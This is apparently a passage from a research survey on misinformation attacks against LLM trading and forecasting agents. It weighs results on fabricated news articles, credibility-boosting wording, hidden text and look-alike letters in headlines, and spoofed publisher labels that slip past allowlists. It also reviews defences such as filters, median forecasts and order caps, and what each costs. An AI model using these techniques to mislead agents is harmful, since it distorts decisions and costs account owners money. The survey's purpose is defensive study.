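Earlier research suggested that models respond to how evidence looks. Wang and Saxena cite *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024) and *ClashEval* (2024), in which models followed outside text that merely looked coherent over what they had learned in training. Zhang and Stadie cite later work in which the style and amount of evidence affected how closely models followed it. Unlike the models in those studies, an agent reading about this morning's events has no knowledge of its own to compare with the text, so wording might matter even more.

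Wang and Saxena tested the effect of wording by rewriting five false items. They tested each item on one stock and ran each version five times. One item, a report of a chief executive's arrest, changed the agent's decision every time. It never did so after they removed either the words pointing to an official source or the words that made the news sound urgent. Wording that presented the news as unconfirmed cut the success rate by 60 to 80 percent, and length made little difference. They conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility.

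Lu and Zhang found no such effect from publisher labels. Their forecasts rose by 0.21 whether they labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure sites or the most common publishers in the corpus.

Both results can be correct, because a label attached to an article differs from a source named in its text. Lu and Zhang's system also forecasts from summaries, and if these leave out the publisher, the label cannot affect the forecast. The models differ too, and sources may influence the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Lu and Zhang's main test less than they influence GPT-4o-mini.

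The two studies also measure different things. Lu and Zhang measure a probability, which can move slightly. A trading agent has to choose an action, and at a low temperature a slight change in the model's preference can reverse that choice completely. For a choice between selling and holding,

P(sell) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

where d is the difference between the model's scores for the two actions and T is the temperature. Suppose that removing a phrase lowers d from 0.5 to −0.5. At Wang and Saxena's temperature of 0.1, the probability of selling falls from 99 to 1 percent. At a temperature of 1, it would fall only from 62 to 38 percent. The drop from 100 percent to zero may therefore reflect a small change in how convincing the item was.

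There are other reasons to doubt that a named source is essential. The drop comes from one item on one stock, and its five runs were probably almost identical. The words Wang and Saxena removed also described the event, since a mention of federal investigators or a trading halt makes it more serious. Another of their arrest reports gives no source for the arrest, yet it changed the decision on all 15 stocks. Zhang and Stadie's fabricated stock articles named no real outlet or journalist but still reversed most opposing forecasts.

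A better test would use many claims and present each in 12 versions, with or without a source in the text, with or without urgent wording, and labelled with an obscure site, a major agency or nothing. The same model would read every version in full, with any label beside the text, and the experimenter would record the size of the order as well as the action. If the labels had an effect, the summary step would be a likely reason why Lu and Zhang found none. If only the sources in the text had an effect, models would seem to ignore labels even when given them. Including true claims would show whether the cues make all news more convincing or only false news.

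### From a changed decision to a loss

As in the Bitcoin test, a changed decision costs the agent's owner money only if the price moves the wrong way. Wang and Saxena measured the effect on the owner's account by replaying two months of real prices for six stocks. The agent had $10,000 of its owner's money and could borrow another $10,000. It kept receiving false good news in one version and false bad news in the other. The table compares each version with a run on ordinary news. Drawdown is the largest percentage fall from the account's peak value.

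| Stock | Good news: final value | Good news: drawdown | Bad news: final value | Bad news: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +15.4 points | +$45 | −1.5 points |
| Microsoft | +$503 | +16.7 points | $0 | 0.0 points |
| Google | +$668 | +6.5 points | −$783 | −4.5 points |
| Meta | +$823 | +3.4 points | +$353 | −5.6 points |
| Micron | +$4,904 | +4.6 points | −$799 | −8.1 points |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | +0.7 points | −$670 | −4.7 points |
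| Average | +$1,309 | +7.9 points | −$309 | −4.1 points |

False good news made the owner richer on five of the six stocks, because their prices happened to rise. Without Micron, the average gain would have been $590. AutoRedTrader's false news also mostly raised returns.

The larger drawdowns reflect the added risk from false good news. Each item led the agent to hold about $16,000 of shares, so a 10 percent price drop would have cost $1,600, or 16 percent of the owner's own money. False bad news kept the agent out of the market, which reduced its risk and its average profit.

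The zero for Microsoft suggests that an agent with no shares could not profit or lose by deciding to sell. If so, some of the changed decisions in the main test may not have affected the account either.

The replay also leaves out an important source of losses, because it uses historical prices, which did not react to the invented news. In a real hoax, Orvane's shares might fall from $50 to $46 before the company denies the report. An agent that sold at $46 would miss the recovery and lose 8 percent of the shares' original value. Prices also fell and then recovered in the 2013 hoax.

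An agent can also harm a customer by recommending unsuitably risky investments. *Sell Me This Stock* tested eight models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 23-turn conversations about investments in which the models' tools returned manipulated data. In 65 to 99 percent of turns, the models made recommendations that did not match the customer's stated attitude to risk. The usual score for recommendation quality barely changed, because it measures general relevance and does not distinguish risky shares from safe ones. The experimenters supplied the manipulated data directly, so this too was a test of the data's influence, not of whether agents would retrieve it.

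### Altered headlines and other attacks

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines before a trading system read them and measured the resulting losses. They did not test retrieval. Their system combines a price forecast with a language model's rating of the news for ten large US stocks, and they ran it over 14 months. In each trial they altered the headlines about one stock on one day, either by adding negative text that a human reader would not see or by replacing letters in the company's name with look-alikes from another alphabet.

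The look-alike letters stop the system from matching a headline to its company, so it misses genuine news, but they add no false claim. With FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, this happened to 99 percent of the altered headlines. The system made a different decision on every affected day, but the effect on its 14-month return ranged from a loss of 17.7 percentage points to a gain of 4.6. On average, the return fell by 3.7 points from 19.2 percent.

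That average is surprisingly large. Without any news, the system returned 7.9 percent, so the news added 11.3 points over the whole period. Losing one stock's headlines for one day lowered the return by about a third of that, on average. It may be that any early change alters all the later trades and that the unaltered run was lucky, in which case almost any disturbance would lower the return on average. Rerunning the system with a harmless change, such as a slightly different starting sum, would test this.

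Rizvani and colleagues also tested nine other models, all since superseded. The attack using look-alike letters changed returns, up or down, by an average of 0.5 points for o3, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 4.0 for FinGPT. They report that it affected 8 percent of days for o3, 45 percent for GPT-5 and 80 percent for FinGPT. But for all nine models, the share of affected days equals the drop in correctly matched headlines to one decimal place, so these percentages may describe headlines rather than changed decisions.

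*TradeTrap* (2025) divides a trading agent into four parts, which gather information, form a strategy, track positions and carry out trades. It tests attacks on each part, including fabricated market data. According to Wang and Saxena, it disturbs components inside the operator's system, so it tests what happens after false data arrives, not whether a search would return it.

Studies of multi-agent trading also concentrate on steps after retrieval. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* tests attacks on analyst, researcher, trader and risk manager agents, using six technology stocks. Its abstract reports weaknesses in every role but gives no retrieval rate. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026), as Wang and Saxena describe it, bypasses retrieval by inserting false social media posts directly into the evidence an analyst agent reads.

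## Defences at each stage and what they cost

Some defences lower exposure and others lower influence, but nearly all those that researchers have tested also act on genuine news. They therefore discard news, change decisions or add calls to the model even when nobody has planted a false text.

### Approved publishers and signed sources

The earliest defence is to admit only approved publishers, before the search. Lu and Zhang limited their Qwen2.5-7B forecaster to the 2,000 most frequent of the roughly 10,600 publishers in their corpus. With this list, five false articles from obscure publishers flipped 14 percent of forecasts, compared with 74 percent without it. The 14 percent is close to the 12 percent that flip by chance. The list barely changed the Brier score on ordinary news (0.248 with it, 0.250 without).

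However, the list checked only the publisher label, which anyone publishing an article can write. When the labels falsely named approved publishers, 77 percent of forecasts flipped. Checking provenance requires evidence of origin that publishers cannot simply write, such as a verified web domain or a digital signature on the news feed.

How often a site publishes is also a poor basis for approving it. The Pravda sites published about 24,000 articles each in 2024, while the average publisher in Lu and Zhang's corpus had about 1,600 articles over 16 months. Some of the network's output is not in English, but a list of the most frequent publishers could still include sites like these.

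A claim can be false even when its origin is verified. Zhang and Stadie did not test a list of approved sources, but they expect that one would admit paid press-release wires. They cite a September 2021 case in which one such wire, GlobeNewswire, carried a fraudulent release announcing a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin rose about 30 percent before Walmart denied the partnership.

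Wang and Saxena suggest a stricter rule that the agent act only on claims the company itself has signed, for example in a filing on EDGAR, the US markets regulator's database. They point out that a signature establishes who made a claim, not whether it is true. Zhang and Stadie cite a hoax takeover offer for Avon that appeared on EDGAR in 2015, when Avon's shares rose 20 percent.

The stricter rule also delays the agent's response to true news. If a newspaper correctly reported that Orvane had lost its largest customer, an agent that waited for a company filing would sell later than investors who acted on the report.

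### Filters after retrieval

A filter lowers exposure by removing retrieved passages before the agent makes its decision. Commercial filters such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails screen for planted instructions, sensitive data and irrelevant text, but a false news report may contain none of these.

Zhang and Stadie adapted the method to fabricated news. The forecasting model first classifies each of its five passages separately as fabricated or genuine, then forecasts from those it classified as genuine, or from the question alone if there are none. They tested this with Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash under forced exposure. The filter removed 99.7 percent of the fabricated articles and cut the reversal rate on stock questions from 74 to 23 percent, not far above the rate expected by chance.

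It also removed 34 percent of the genuine passages. It removed 47 percent of the genuine new articles that the experimenters added as a control, and new articles are the ones a trading agent most needs.

The filter's trade-off looks worse when the system does its own searching. A single hybrid search found the fabricated article in 17 percent of runs, so at these rates the filter would discard about 1.7 genuine passages and 0.17 fabricated ones per run. That is a ratio of ten to one, even in an archive with a planted article on every question.

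**Perplexity filters** remove text that is unusually predictable. Lu and Zhang's false articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, against 8.9 for genuine news. Their cutoff removed every false article and 5 percent of the genuine news. They do not report how losing the genuine articles affected accuracy.

The gap is wide partly because Qwen2.5-7B both wrote the articles and measured their perplexity. When another model measured it, the filter caught 92 percent. Zhang and Stadie scored their own fabricated stock articles with a different detector of machine-written text, and only about a third fell outside the range of genuine news.

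A perplexity filter measures how predictable a text is, not whether it is true, so it would discard an accurate earnings summary that a news agency had generated by machine and keep a hoax that a person had typed. It could still offset the ranking advantage that some retrievers give to machine-written text.

**Reliability scoring** tries to judge the claims themselves. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, have a language model break each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. A model then rates each statement's credibility from 0 to 10, by asking whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them is genuine. The system ranks statements by

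reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

where relevance is cosine similarity to the query and α sets the balance. It keeps the highest-ranked statements and links them into a chain of reasoning.

The tests of ReliableRAG used small, older models and questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. With Llama3-8B on the HotPotQA question set, ordinary retrieval gave exactly the right answer to 49.9 percent of questions, but this fell to 19.3 percent when each question had one false document. ReliableRAG raised it to 53.4 percent with ideal credibility scores and to 40.3 percent with scores that a model had produced.

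Much of the benefit therefore depends on already knowing which statements are false. Just excluding documents that the model rated as unreliable reached 38.6 percent, almost as high as the full ReliableRAG method. ReliableRAG had a clearer lead on the other two question sets, with 29.9 against 23.4 percent and 19.5 against 15.3 percent.

The method would probably help less with breaking news, which the model cannot have learned in training. Suppose the model rates "Orvane lost its largest customer" and "Orvane kept its largest customer" equally credible, at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their relevance to the query is 0.9 and 0.8. With α at 0.5, they score 0.75 and 0.70, which is the same order as ranking them by relevance alone.

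### Separate forecasts and the median

Some false text will get past other defences, so another approach limits how much it can affect the decision. The system makes several forecasts from separate sets of documents and reports their median.

Suppose seven forecasters each estimate the probability that Orvane's shares will fall this week. In the second row, two of them have read a false article, and in the third row, four have:

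| Forecasters with a false article | The seven forecasts, in order | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35, 0.38, 0.40, **0.42**, 0.45, 0.48, 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.42, **0.45**, 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.35, 0.42, 0.50, **0.85**, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

With two false articles, the average crosses 0.5 but the median hardly moves, because the middle forecast, the fourth, still comes from genuine news. The median would be the same even if the two misled forecasters had said 0.99. With three, the median can be no higher than the highest genuine forecast. With four, the median comes from a false article and is further from the genuine forecasts than the average is.

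Lu and Zhang tested a defence that makes one forecast per retrieved document and one with no document, usually about seven forecasts. A single false article flipped 18 percent of forecasts, compared with 56 percent without the defence. Five false articles, usually a majority, flipped 52 percent, compared with 74 percent. The defence reduces the influence of false articles but not the system's exposure to them, since it still reads everything it retrieves.

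It also improved the Brier score on ordinary news from 0.250 to 0.222. That benefit may be specific to these small models, whose forecasts rose with the number of documents they read, regardless of content.

Zhang and Stadie tested partitioned retrieval, in which they split the archive into eight parts and had each of eight runs search only its own part. Most runs therefore cannot retrieve a given fabricated article, because it is stored in another part. The run that can retrieve it is more likely to do so, because the article is ranked against only an eighth of the genuine passages. In their test, 14 percent of runs retrieved the fabricated article, or about one of the eight on average.

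The reversal rate was 82 percent when the article was forced into all eight runs and 14 percent when it was placed in only one. This comparison overstates how well the defence would work in use. When the systems did their own searching, an ordinary group of eight runs reversed 20 percent of opposing forecasts and the partitioned group reversed 15 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

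A median can suppress true news in the same way. If only one outlet correctly reports that Orvane has lost its customer, one or two forecasts will reflect the report, and the median will change little. Partitioning reduced the response to a genuine new article by about a third.

### Combining the defences

Zhang and Stadie then ran the filter inside each of the eight parts. With one fabricated article in the archive, 11 percent of opposing forecasts reversed, close to the 9 percent that reversed when they reran the undefended group of eight. In both forecasting papers, articles adapted to a defence made it less effective, and enough of them also weakened the combined defence.

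The table shows the downsides of the defences when no false article is present. The third column gives the share of decisions that changed when Zhang and Stadie reran the undefended system without changes.

| Defence | Decisions changed | Changed by a rerun | Genuine passages discarded | Model calls per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 27% | 18% | 34% | 6 |
| Partitioned retrieval | 21% | 9% | none | 8 |
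| Both | 29% | 9% | 39% | 48 |

The 48 calls consist of 40 to judge passages (five in each of eight runs) and eight to forecast. The simplest system makes one call. At 48 calls per share, an agent that follows 100 shares would make 4,800 calls per round of decisions.

Excluding changes that also appeared in a simple rerun, the combined defences changed about 20 percent of clean decisions. Many of these became decisions not to trade, since the share of forecasts too small to trade on rose from 62 to 76 percent. Zhang and Stadie found no clear loss of accuracy from either defence alone, but their test was too small to detect a difference of a few points. The owner might therefore lose little by trading less, or might miss profitable trades.

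Partitioned retrieval also requires control of the index. Zhang and Stadie point out that a system searching the open web cannot split it into eight parts, so the filter is the only defence they tested that such a system can use. Lu and Zhang's version avoids this problem by separating the documents after the search returns them. A web-searching agent could use it, although one that reads 22 passages would need 23 forecasts. Nobody has tested it on the large commercial designs, which are the most exposed.

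### Review by several agents

Wang and Saxena tested whether several agents resist false news better than one. They compared three designs, each ending with the trader from their main tests. In the linear design, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader. In the star design, three analysts cover the company's finances, its price indicators and market sentiment, and an aggregator combines their reports for the trader. In the debate design, three analysts exchange views over two rounds and the trader reads the whole discussion.

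Each design faced five false items on eight stocks, five times each. Wang and Saxena compared the resulting actions first with the single agent's clean decisions and then with the design's own:

| Design | Changed from the single agent's decision | Changed from the design's own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| Linear | 28% | 31% |
| Star | 9% | 9.5% |
| Debate | 74% | 83.5% |

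The false claim reappeared in at least one analyst's output in every run, so the star and linear designs reduced the claim's influence but not exposure to it. Wang and Saxena explain that the trader in these designs receives a hedged summary instead of the original claim, whereas a debate makes it look as if three analysts agree. An invented event changed every decision under the debate design and 12 percent of decisions under the star design.

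A star design that traded less often in general would produce the same result. Wang and Saxena checked for this and found that the star design traded as often as the single agent on ordinary news. But the ordinary news led to a trade on only one of the eight stocks, so a trader that always held would have looked almost the same. They acknowledge that this check could not detect a small effect.

The tests did not include a true report of a major event. If the star design ignored true reports as often as false ones, its 9 percent would reflect caution about all news.

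The three analysts also read the same feed, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Wang and Saxena consider agreement between separate feeds a stronger defence but did not test it. Zhang and Stadie similarly propose counting near-identical articles as one source. Either rule would make the agent wait for a second report, and one about a small company might appear hours later or not at all.

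### Checks against market data

As a safeguard, Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin agent a summary of past prices to compare with the news before it chose an action. The summary covers a window such as the last 30 trading days and includes returns, volatility, the largest fall from a peak and unusual movements. The agent also receives a description of what followed earlier periods with similar price patterns.

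| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation exposure rate (MER) | 69.00% | 41.66% |
| Decision change rate | 26.67% | 18.33% |
| Days changed, of 60 | 16 | 11 |
| Return | +22.27% | +32.26% |

The fall in exposure is too large to be chance if the agent retrieved 300 items in each run, unlike the five-day difference in changed decisions. The fall is hard to explain, though, because a summary that arrives after retrieval can help the agent disregard a false article but cannot change whether the search returned it. Liu and colleagues conclude that market evidence helps the agent "filter or resist" misleading news, but they do not explain how it lowers MER.

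There are at least three possible explanations:

- The summary may have become part of the search query. FinMem's query includes a description of the agent, and in Liu and colleagues' version the agent's profile also covers recent price movements. A query with more about prices would rank the news differently.
- The two runs may have drifted apart. A safeguard that changed a few early decisions would also change the agent's memory and, through AutoRedTrader's feedback, the false articles that it faced later.
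- The similar past periods may have counted as retrieved items. Without the safeguard, about 3.5 of every five items were false. Adding three items of market data a day would lower MER to about 43 percent without removing a single false article.

There is little sign that the safeguard helped the agent resist false news once it had retrieved it. Without the safeguard, the agent retrieved about 207 false items and changed its decision on 16 days, or 7.7 days per 100 false items. With the safeguard, it retrieved about 125 and changed its decision on 11 days, or 8.8 per 100. An experimenter could separate the explanations by saving the false articles and the agent's memory from the first run, then replaying each day with and without the summary while recording the queries.

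Price data is also a weak check on an invented event. It can expose a false claim that Orvane's shares have risen for ten days, but not a false claim that a customer left overnight. Consistent with this, GPT-4o ignored invented indicators in Wang and Saxena's tests but usually followed invented events. If other agents have already sold, the falling live price could even seem to confirm a false report.

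### Limits on the order

As a final option, Wang and Saxena propose capping how far one unconfirmed report can change the agent's holdings, and requiring stronger evidence for larger changes. This reduces the loss from each changed decision, but not the agent's exposure to false texts or the number of decisions they change.

In their two-month replay, a cap at a tenth of the agent's $20,000 maximum would have cut the loss on a 10 percent price fall from $1,600 to $200. The cap would also shrink the gains from true but unconfirmed news by the same proportion. Wang and Saxena did not test such limits, but they expect firms to adopt them early because the limits need no new system for signing news. Some brokers already require a person to approve each order, but none of these studies tested that rule.
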